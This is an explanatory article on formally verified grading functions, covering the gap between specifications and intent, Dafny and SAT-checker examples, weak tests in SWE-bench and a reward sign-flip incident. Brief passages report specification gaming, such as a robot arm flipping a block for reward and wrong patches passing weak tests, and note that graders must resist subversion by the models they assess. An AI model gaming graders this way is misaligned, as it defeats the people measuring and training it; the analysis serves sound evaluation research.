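# Formally verified grading functions and the limits of their specifications

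## What a proof about a grading function establishes

A grading function, or grader, is a program that takes an AI system's output and returns a pass, a fail or a score. It may be three lines that compare a number with a stored answer, or a large harness that rebuilds a software project and runs its tests. Researchers have begun to combine grading with formal verification, in which a machine checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Such a proof holds for every input the statement covers, which no finite set of tests can match, but it does not establish whether the statement captures what the person who set the task wanted.

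One of the two main uses of graders is to measure a system's success rate on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives a system a reported problem from a popular Python project and runs the project's tests on the proposed fix. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

Grading functions are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces outputs for a prompt, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It replaced the reward model used in the older method, a second neural network trained on human preferences, with a verification function. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025)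 defines the grader as a function $v:(p,y)\mapsto\{0,1,\ldots,K\}$ from a prompt $p$ and an output $y$ to a score. Typical graders run unit tests on code or check mathematical answers for an exact match.

The same grading function can be used for both evaluation and fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service, which the company is phasing out, where a developer writes a Python function `grade(sample, item)` that returns a number and uses it for either purpose.

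*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, lists low cost and determinism as advantages of a program over a learned judge, and adds that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". That condition is demanding, and a proof about the grader does not show that it is met.

### Programs, specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs to accept. For an ordinary program, it usually consists of a precondition, which is a formula that picks out the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which is a formula that the result must satisfy whenever the input was valid. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

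Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier (a tool that checks by proof whether code meets its stated conditions). The method adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
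  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. The type `nat` already restricts n to 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the code needs no separate precondition, which would go on a line starting with `requires`. The two `invariant` lines are there for the proof, and they show how a finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs. Before the loop starts, i and s are both 0, so s = i(i + 1)/2 holds. If it holds at the start of a round, it also holds at the end, because the round raises i by one and adds the new value to s, which gives i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. The loop stops when i equals n, and the formula is then the postcondition. Dafny passes each of these steps to an automated solver. In other tools, such as the proof assistant Lean, the user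 constructs the proof more explicitly and a small trusted program checks it.

Verification takes a lot of work. Tan reports that published efforts often needed between three and ten lines of proof for each line of code. The operating-system kernel seL4 shows the benefit. Its developers finished proving its C code correct against a specification in 2009, and the project reports no functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of use. Defects did turn up in unverified configurations of the same kernel and in the parts that the proof assumes are correct. This is the project's own count, but the contrast within one code base is hard to explain without the proof.

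The seL4 project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The project still tests proven code, partly to confirm that the interface is what the developers intended, and describes this as testing the specification.

### Two arrangements that share a name

"Verified grading" can mean that someone has proven the grader's own code correct, or that the grader is a program verifier or proof checker that tests each submission against a formal statement. These provide different guarantees.

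SAT solver competitions use grading code that has been proven correct. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and decides whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. A "yes" is easy to check by plugging in the assignment. A "no" needs a certificate, often a long one, and a separate program to check it. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) argued for proving the checker correct rather than the solver, because the checker is much smaller and can serve every solver that writes certificates in the agreed format. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules now require every entrant in the main track to produce such certificates, and the organisers supply pipelines of formally verified checkers to check them, so nobody has to trust the solver.

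When a program verifier is the grader, the proof comes with the submission. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models this way in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. In one example, a method `Find` searches an array `a` for a value `x` and returns a position `i`. The model is given three postconditions and has to write the code and the annotations the verifier needs. The position must lie between 0 and the length of the array; if it is smaller than the length, the element there must equal `x`; and no earlier element may equal `x`. A result equal to the length means "not found". Without the condition about earlier elements, the verifier would also certify a program that ignores the array's contents and always returns its length, because that program satisfies the other two conditions on every input.

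Ma and colleagues reject any submission whose specification differs from the one the model received, to prevent the model from deleting such a condition. This check cannot supply a condition that the specification's author left out, and in their code-generation task the specification is "the only statement of what the program is for".

A proof that a grader's code is correct does not establish that the grader's input describes the intended problem. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a school timetable is possible, and encodes the problem as a formula with one rule wrong. A proven checker correctly accepts a certificate that the formula has no solution. The timetable could still be possible, because the wrong rule may be what makes the formula unsolvable.

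*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on proving whole computer systems, argues that more verification can close part of the gap. If engineers prove the application, the compiler and the processor together, they no longer need to trust the specifications of the layers in between, because any mistake there that mattered would make the combined proof fail. They still have to trust the top and bottom specifications. For a grader, the top specification defines which outputs pass, so engineers would still have to trust the specification at issue here.

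### The argument in three sets

Fix one task and consider all the outputs a system might submit. Let I be the set of outputs that meet the intended task, meaning what the person who set it wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Let S be the set that meets the specification, and G the set that the running grader accepts. The grader errs on an output when the output belongs to exactly one of G and I. Mathematicians write that collection as G Δ I, the symmetric difference, and it obeys

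$$G \,\Delta\, I \;\subseteq\; (G \,\Delta\, S)\,\cup\,(S \,\Delta\, I).$$

To see why, suppose the grader and the intended task disagree on an output. If the grader also disagrees with the specification, the output is in the first part. If the grader agrees with the specification, then the specification must disagree with the intended task, so the output is in the second part.

A proof that G = S shows that the first part is empty, so the grading errors are exactly S Δ I. Outputs in S but outside I are false accepts, which are wrong outputs that the grader passes. Outputs in I but outside S are false rejects, which are correct outputs that it fails. A specification is weak if some wrong outputs satisfy it.

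The argument also applies to graders that return numerical scores. If g(y) is the grader's score for an output y, s(y) is the score the specification prescribes, and i(y) is the score y should get under the intended task, then |g(y) − i(y)| ≤ |g(y) − s(y)| + |s(y) − i(y)|. A proof that the grader meets its specification shows that the first term on the right is zero but does not reduce the second.

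Both kinds of error occur in practice, with or without formal methods. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. This was a false accept, and it did not require a bug in the reward code. In an example of a false reject, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated flight-booking task. The grader failed the attempt, although Anthropic judges that the customer was better off.

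An airline might judge otherwise, which shows a weakness in the argument. The set I is well defined only if people agree on what the task was. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on an output. Where they would not, the size of S Δ I depends on which expert is judging. The proof about the grader can still be valid, because G and S are both well defined.

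Many proofs about checkers establish only that everything the grader accepts meets the specification (G is contained in S), not that the grader accepts everything that meets it. For example, Tan notes that a program verifier can fail to verify a correct program because its annotations give the solver too little information. We can count that program as a disagreement between G and S, or we can add "comes with a proof the tool can check" to the specification and count it as a false reject caused by the specification, but the number of misgraded programs is the same either way.

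### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a grader receives 1,000 submissions, of which 600 are correct. The specification accepts 80 of the 400 incorrect submissions and rejects 40 of the 600 correct ones. The grader's code also has a bug, perhaps a flipped sign in a comparison that runs on only some submissions, which makes it misgrade 15 more submissions that the specification classifies correctly.

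The grader makes 80 + 40 + 15 = 135 errors. An engineer repairs the code and proves that it implements the specification, which removes the 15 errors and leaves 120. A report could now accurately describe the grader as formally verified, but 80 of the 640 submissions it passes are wrong (one in eight), and it fails 40 of the 600 correct submissions (one in fifteen).

The example was kind to the proof in one respect: the bug and the specification never went wrong on the same submission. With only two possible verdicts, a grader that departs from a wrong verdict lands on the right one. The exact count is therefore

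$$|G \,\Delta\, I| = |G \,\Delta\, S| + |S \,\Delta\, I| - 2\,|(G \,\Delta\, S)\cap(S \,\Delta\, I)|.$$

Suppose the bug still flips 15 verdicts, but 10 of them are among the specification's 120 mistakes. The buggy grader then makes 15 + 120 − 20 = 115 errors, and fixing the bug raises the total to 120. So a proof that G = S need not lower the number of grading errors. It does guarantee that all the remaining errors come from the specification, which is usually shorter than the code and which a person can read.

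### A sorting task with a missing condition

Reading it does not always help, as the standard classroom example shows. The task is to sort a list of integers. An author writes down the property that seems to define sorting, that no element is larger than a later one, and forgets to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Here is a complete Dafny submission for that specification:

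```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

It verifies. The postcondition concerns pairs of positions in the output, an empty list has no such pairs, and so the condition holds for every input. The other arrangement fares no better. This Python grader implements the same specification:

```
def grade(numbers, out):
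    for k in range(len(out) - 1):
        if out[k] > out[k + 1]:
            return 0.0
    return 1.0
```

It is easy to prove that the function returns 1.0 exactly when `out` is in order, but it also gives the empty list full marks. Its body never uses `numbers`, the list to sort, and the Dafny postcondition likewise omits `a`. Both graders therefore accept a correct answer for one input as a correct answer for any other.

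The University of Maryland's *Sorting* notes point out that a function that returns an ordered list is not necessarily a sorting function. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives the example of a program that writes the numbers 1 to n into the array. The program destroys the data but keeps the array's length, so it would still pass if the specification were amended only to compare lengths.

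The usual fix is to add a second postcondition, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires every value to occur as often in the output as in the input. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) uses both postconditions and adds a lemma that two ordered sequences with the same multiset must be identical. For integers, then, exactly one output passes for each input, so S and I can be made to coincide for the returned list, at least in a task this small.

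This success depends on the inputs being integers. According to the Washington slide, a stable sort, which leaves records with equal keys in their original order, needs an even more complicated specification. The two conditions above accept wrong outputs if the task requires stability, while a specification that requires stability rejects correct outputs if the task does not.

A proven theorem can be useful even if its postcondition is far weaker than "ordered". *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a theorem about a function that must reorder an array to follow the order of a second array. The postcondition is `True`, so the theorem establishes only that the function returns some result without failing, within two bounds on input length. As a grading specification, it would pass any function that finishes normally, whatever the function returned.

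The sorting grader also shows how a bug can hide a weak specification. Suppose its code began with `last = out[0]`, intended for comparing each element with the one before. That line raises an error on an empty list, and OpenAI's service, for example, scores any Python grader that raises an error as 0. The buggy grader would therefore correctly reject the empty list. An engineer trying to prove the code correct would find and fix the unsafe line, and the empty list would then pass.

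## Which grading errors a proof can remove

Graders that run tests are ordinary software and go wrong in ordinary ways. Suppose a grader for coding tasks runs a project's tests, collects the log and decides like this:

```
def grade(log):
    failures = [line for line in log if line.startswith("FAILED")]
    return 1.0 if not failures else 0.0
```

The function works as long as every test runs and the log reports each failure in the expected words. If the submitted code crashes the test process before the first test, or the process runs out of time before any test has failed, the log contains no failures and the submission gets full marks. The function also ignores skipped tests, which the log might mark as `SKIPPED`, and tests that broke during setup, which it might mark as `ERROR`. The engineer had the right idea of what a pass should mean, but the code doesn't implement it. These errors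 belong to G Δ S, the disagreement between grader and specification, which a proof can reduce to zero.

Other faults appear when a grader scores many submissions at once. Suppose two runs share one results file. Run A writes "fail", and run B overwrites it with "pass" before the grader reads A's verdict. This is a race, meaning the result depends on the order in which the processes access the file. A grader can also credit a score to the wrong submission, for instance by listing verdicts in the order the runs finished and pairing them with submissions in the order they arrived. If three submissions finish in the order 2, 3, 1, each receives another's score.

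A proof's advantage over testing is largest for race conditions. Two runs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof covers all of them, while each test of the grader tries only one.

### A specification for a test-running grader

The specification might be that the grader returns a pass if and only if every listed test ran to completion and passed on the submitted code, and the submission could not alter the tests or the recorded result.

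Read literally, that sentence has a flaw. It makes "could not alter" one of the conditions for a pass, so a grader with no protection at all could satisfy the specification by failing everything. It is better to split the sentence into two requirements. Let c be a submission, T the list of tests for its task, and out(t, c) the outcome of test t on c in the run at hand, which is one of passed, failed, error, skipped or timeout. The first requirement is

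$$\text{record}(c)=\text{pass} \iff T\neq\emptyset \ \text{ and }\ \text{out}(t,c)=\text{passed for every } t\in T.$$

The second is that the tests stay as the task's author wrote them throughout the run, and that only the grader can write record(c).

In "if and only if", "only if" means that no submission gets a pass without passing its tests, and "if" means that every submission that passes its tests gets a pass. With "only if" alone, a grader that failed every submission would meet the specification.

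**"Every listed test"** makes the verdict depend on a list that the task supplies. The faulty function above checked only the log, so it missed tests that never ran. Without the condition T ≠ ∅, an empty list would give every submission a pass, much as the empty list passed the sorting grader. The proof takes the list as given, and choosing which tests belong on it is a separate decision (SWE-bench, for instance, runs only some of a project's test files).

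Under the requirement "ran to completion and passed", only one of the five outcomes is acceptable. A program verifier helps by making the engineer handle all five. Dafny, for example, rejects a case analysis that omits one. The specification also has to state the time limit. If the limit is 60 seconds, a test that takes 59 seconds on an idle machine may time out on a busy one, so the same code can receive two different verdicts, both correct under the specification. An author who wants a verdict that doesn't depend on the machine's load has to write a different specification.

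**"On the submitted code"** rules out the shared results file, the mixed-up order, and a leftover copy of an earlier submission. One way to implement it is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, when the submission arrives. The grader then hashes the copy under test and files the verdict under that hash. The engineer can then prove that every verdict filed under a hash came from a run on code with that hash, but has to assume that no two submissions share one.

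The second requirement is harder to meet because no proof about the grader's code can establish it. A submission is a program, so the grader has to run it where it cannot reach the tests or the record. NIST, the US standards agency, also holds that scoring functions must resist subversion by the models they assess.

### What the proof takes for granted

A theorem that a running program meets its specification always assumes that the machine behaves as the model of it describes. In *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, Tan, Heule and Myreen state the assumptions for a program that checks the certificates SAT solvers produce when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable. The checker is written in CakeML, and the theorem assumes CakeML's standard processor setup and a mathematical model of the file system. It guarantees that the program ends without faults such as reading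 past the end of an array, although the program may run out of memory. The proof covers the machine code, so a compiler bug cannot make the program that runs differ from the one proved correct.

Most projects do not carry their proofs all the way down to the running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The system includes two programs for checking these proofs. One is slow and written in Lean, and the team has proven that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is fast enough for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ program matches the Lean one, but their agreement has only been tested, not proven. Anthropic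 does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and checking this requires someone to read the Lean statements by hand.

A test-running grader depends on far more than a SAT checker does. It needs a language interpreter and a test framework, starts other processes, reads a clock, and relies on the operating system for isolation. Engineers have to verify or trust each of these dependencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly says that verified boundaries between components that several AI agents build together would require verified compilers or language runtimes underneath.

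A proof also relies on the hardware and the proof tool working correctly. A contributor to the forum thread *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?* mentions Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, and cosmic rays, which can flip them by chance. The contributor also lists incorrect axioms. These are especially damaging because contradictory axioms let a proof tool derive any statement, including that a broken grader is correct.

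Practitioners find bugs in code even after a proof. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Will Wilson's company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests. Antithesis sells software testing, so Wilson has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the seL4 project also continues to test its proven code.

### SAT checkers, where the specification is nearly complete

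For SAT certificates, a proof can remove almost all grading errors, because the specification consists of two short definitions. The first defines the DIMACS file format. Apart from a header, a DIMACS file is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of numbers ending in 0, where 5 stands for variable 5 and −5 for its negation. The second defines a formula as satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. For example, a file with the two clauses `1 0` and `-1 0` is unsatisfiable, since variable 1 would have to be both true and false.

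The theorem about cake_lpr uses little more than a grammar of the file format and a semantics of the formulas. If the program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the file named in its first argument exists and parses as a formula that no assignment satisfies. Lammich, in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, verified a different checker against the same two kinds of definition.

The theorem guarantees that cake_lpr cannot declare a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, whatever the certificate contains. Many solvers write certificates in a format called DRAT, which a separate program, DRAT-trim, converts into the format that cake_lpr reads. The theorem does not cover DRAT-trim, so a conversion error may make cake_lpr reject a correct answer, but it cannot cause a false accept.

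The parser is a weaker point, because the theorem uses it to define what a file means. If the parser read every file as the two contradictory clauses above, the theorem could still be true, but the checker would declare every problem unsatisfiable. Tan and colleagues guard against this by also proving that if their program prints any formula as a DIMACS file and parses the result, it gets the same formula back. This proof covers only files as the program would print them, so the parser could in principle still misread an unusual but valid layout.

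The theorem also covers only the "only if" direction, so cake_lpr can still reject a valid proof, for example because it runs out of memory. By default, it reserves 4 GB for its heap, where it keeps most of its data, but Tan and colleagues recommend 64 GB for competition machines because some problems need it. This one-sided guarantee suits a competition, where the main danger is that a solver wrongly answers "no". The annual SAT competitions use cake_lpr to audit solvers' outputs, according to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*.

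This works well because the question is already mathematical before anyone writes a specification, and the same two definitions apply to every submitted formula. A test-running grader, by contrast, needs a new list T for every task, and each list can contain its own errors.

### A reward with the wrong sign

A specification can also be short and easy to get backwards. OpenAI researchers reported a case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained language models to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People compared possible continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices to give each continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). Training also penalised the model for drifting away from natural text. With π for the model in training, ρ for the original model and β for the strength of the penalty, the number to maximise was

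$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

The model that maximises the average of R generates each continuation with probability proportional to ρ(y|x)e^{r(x,y)/β}, so it writes like the original model but favours continuations with high scores.

Then a refactor, a rewrite of code meant to preserve its behaviour, flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers note that this alone would usually produce incoherent text. If R as a whole changes sign, the penalty becomes a bonus for text that is unlikely under the original model. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which cancelled this effect, so training still favoured natural text. In effect, training maximised −r minus the usual penalty, and the optimal model for that objective gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)e^{−r(x,y)/β}.

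Suppose the original model assigns equal probability to two continuations, their scores are +1 and −1, and β is 0.5. The correct objective then favours the better continuation by e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, while the flipped objective favours the worse one by the same ratio.

The researchers told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeller stop the training.

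A forum thread on verified toolchains began with someone who wanted to prevent a disaster in which "we solved alignment but we died anyways because of a race condition". A reply added another worry, sign flips in the reward function. Another contributor answered that formal methods cannot really help with sign flips, because getting the sign right is probably part of the specification, and a theorem prover helps with that little more than a whiteboard or some unit tests would.

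Whether a proof catches a flipped sign in the reward code depends on where the specification comes from. If the specification requires only that the trainer receive whatever the function `reward` returns, and the flip is inside `reward`, the proof succeeds and the model still learns the wrong thing. If the specification instead requires that, of two continuations with the same penalty, the one with the higher r gets the higher R, the flipped code reverses every such comparison. The proof then fails and the engineer finds the bug, but only because someone wrote down, separately from the code, that a higher r is better.

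For a refactor, the old code is another independent source. An engineer can try to prove that the new version returns the same number as the old one on every input. If the old version had the sign right, that proof would also have failed, and nobody would have needed to state which direction was good. But an equivalence proof would have preserved a sign error that was already in the old code.

The contributor's remark about unit tests is fair for this bug. A global sign flip affects every comparison, so one test with a clearly good and a clearly bad continuation would have exposed it. A proof is more useful when the flip affects only a rare case. The OpenAI researchers gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the expected range of positions. If a bug had changed only that value to +1, tests on ordinary continuations would have missed it, while a proof against a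 specification that includes the −1 would have had to cover that branch.

The proof also has to cover how the training code uses the grade. Even if a grader is proven to return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training will favour failures if the code treats that number as a loss to minimise.

### How much of the surrounding system engineers can verify

In the same forum thread, a contributor objects that formal verification suits small programs that run on simple hardware and whose developers can take a long time. AI systems meet none of these conditions, and neither does PyTorch, the library researchers use to write much of their training code.

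AI-written proofs are weakening this objection where it concerns time. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a comparable project had taken three specialists five months. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project that aims to use AI to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees, including isolation between customers whose queries share a graphics processor. A grader that runs many submissions on one machine needs the same kind of isolation guarantee.

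Other proposals use proofs more selectively. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities designed to protect trained models against the most capable state attackers. The design combines strict partitioning, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and formally verified protocols for communication between the partitions. Physical separation provides some of the protection that would otherwise require proofs about software. *AI Security Priorities* suggests formally verified logging to guarantee that an audit trail is complete and unaltered. For a grader, such a log could support the requirement that only the grader can write the recorded result.

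Even when proofs take less work, someone still has to write the specification. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about companies that automate verification, that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who head the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that having AI write the specifications as well can give developers a false sense of security.

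## How unit tests act as a specification for coding tasks

Most graders for coding tasks run unit tests. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and checks something about the result. If a test suite uses the inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_k$ and makes the checks $a_1,\ldots,a_k$, its specification accepts the set of programs

$$S=\{P : a_i(P(x_i))\ \text{holds for}\ i=1,\ldots,k\}.$$

Unit tests that check k inputs accept any program that behaves as asserted on those inputs, whatever it does on others. When a task has infinitely many possible inputs, some wrong programs will always pass, such as one that stores the k expected answers and returns nonsense for everything else. A formally verified test runner will still pass such a program.

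Honest mistakes get through in the same way. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe ChatGPT's wrong answer to a task from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The function should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. In simplified form, ChatGPT wrote:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    found = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
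    return list(set(found))
```

The first line of the body produces the right answer, but the second puts it in a Python set, which does not keep its elements in sorted order. Small numbers often come out in order anyway. The function correctly returns [2, 3, 4] for the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and it passes all of HumanEval's tests. But if both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

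### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses tests that software developers wrote for their own projects. The researchers started with about 93,000 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) to 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept those that the project's maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files.

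A script then split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the task's tests, and the remaining changes became the gold patch, the human-written fix that serves as the reference solution. The researchers ran the tests with and without the gold patch. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed without it and passed with it, check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that a patch does not break existing behaviour. The researchers discarded tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or did not install and run properly, which left 2,294. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software engineers later checked by hand.

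The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the gold patch or the tests from the pull request, although the repository contains the project's older tests. The grader then works as follows:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the test changes from the pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and scores it 0 if that fails too.
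4. It runs the test files and converts the log into a list of tests and their results.
5. It counts the issue as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test appears in the list as passed.

Under the last rule, a missing test counts as a failure. However, the code that reads the logs has had bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier audit, UTBoost, changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified just by repairing that code. Formally verifying the code could have removed those errors.

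The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. A patch that changes nothing passes all 51, since they already passed before the fix, so in a typical task only one test distinguishes a real fix from no fix.

### Tests written to confirm one patch

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular patch, not to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones. The developer knows how the new code works and the maintainers can read it, so one or two tests of the reported problem may be enough for them. The benchmark, however, uses the same tests to judge patches that nobody reads.

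This leads to two kinds of fault. The first is that tests miss behaviour the task requires. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating the point (1, 2) with a certain evaluation setting turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. One coding system's patch instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. This patch passed because no test covered such a point.

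SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests on the patches SWE-bench had accepted from three systems, and 7.8% of them failed.

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered gold patches to make them subtly wrong, then checked whether the tests caught the errors. In 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered patch passed every test. Some of these alterations may be harmless rewrites that their filters missed, which would make the figure too high. They examined 77 of the affected tasks by hand. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs, and in 15 they skipped a path through the code that the gold patch had changed. In another 13, the tests ran the right code but checked too little of the result. For example, a fix to the web framework Django was supposed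 to make a function return a series of page objects, but the test converted the result to a list and compared only the contents, so a function that returned plain lists would also pass. The last 6 tasks depended on something in the environment that the tests did not reproduce.

In the second kind of fault, tests require a detail that is missing from the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to add type hints to the diagrams that Pylint draws. The gold patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but uses another name fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks by searching the logs for import errors,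 but they missed this one.

A test can also check behaviour that belongs to a different issue. In another of OpenAI's examples, a pull request to SymPy fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI found requirements of one kind or the other in more than half of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently.

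Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to write code that handles only the tested inputs, but it also prevents the model from learning arbitrary names the tests rely on. SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, adds requirements and interfaces to its task descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that this reduces ambiguity but also changes the task, since a developer who starts from the original issue doesn't have these details.

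### How likely a wrong program is to pass

Suppose a program gives a wrong result on a share p of inputs. A tester draws k inputs independently at random, and each test catches any wrong result on its input. The program then passes all k tests with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 50 independently drawn random tests with probability about 0.61, and 300 with probability about 0.05. A program that is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs passes 300 such tests with probability 0.74.

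The risk that a wrong program passes grows with the number of attempts. If 64 wrong programs each have an independent 0.05 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.96. Reducing that chance to 0.05 would take about 710 tests instead of 300. This matters for a system that generates many patches and keeps one that passes, and for training, where a model may make many attempts at the same task. Wu and colleagues cite a study of two older repair programs, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

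Real tests are not independent random draws. In a Django task that Yu and colleagues discuss, the program has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 patches from coding systems do not, so they would fail if someone had entered the password as a number. The only password in the test is `'secret'`. A thousand more tests with other string passwords would not have caught the error, although the formula predicts that so many tests almost certainly would. Conversely, one input chosen by a tester who knows where programmers make mistakes can catch an error that hundreds of random inputs would miss.

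Wrong programs are also not independent, as the 25 patches with the same omission show. If all 64 programs in the calculation contained the same error, they would pass or fail together. The chance that at least one passes would fall from 0.96 to 0.05, but if one passed, all 64 would. The expected number of wrong programs that pass is 3.2 either way.

Liu and colleagues used a tool called EvalPlus to measure how a much larger test suite would affect scores on HumanEval. ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs for each task, a program made small changes to these to produce many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected results. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the larger suite. These models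 are long outdated, but the experiment showed early on that weak tests can change a ranking as well as inflate scores.

The researchers also built a smaller suite of about 16 tests per task, partly by keeping tests that had caught wrong programs from models other than the one being scored. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this suite, close to its score on the full one. This suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs, so the choice of tests can matter more than their number.

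### What happens when engineers add tests

Write S(T) for the set of programs that pass every test in a suite T and, as before, I for the set of correct ones. If an engineer adds tests to T to get a larger suite T′, any program that passes T′ also passes T. Therefore

$$S(T')\setminus I \subseteq S(T)\setminus I \quad\text{and}\quad I\setminus S(T') \supseteq I\setminus S(T).$$

The false accepts on the left cannot increase, and the false rejects on the right cannot decrease. Wu and colleagues make the same point about accepted patches, and add that it assumes the set of patches is fixed and the tests give the same result on every run.

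A new test causes no false rejects if every correct program passes it. This is hard to check because the engineer usually has only one program believed to be correct, the gold patch. The engineer may also take the test's expected result from the gold patch, which can itself be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. Every correct program would fail a test that used its output for that date as the expected result.

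Yu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had the model look for and rewrite tests that were too closely tied to the gold patch, such as those that expected an exact error message. Checking the results by hand, they still found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but 10.6% is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the new tests reject.

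Li and colleagues kept a new test only if the gold patch passed it and at least one of their deliberately wrong patches failed it. They also rewrote the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another, and discarded tests that failed on a rewritten version. Together with a language model's review, this removed 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting can expose a test that depends on how the code is written, but not one that requires an arbitrary choice in the visible behaviour, because every rewritten version makes the same choice. Catching those tests depends on the language model's judgement.

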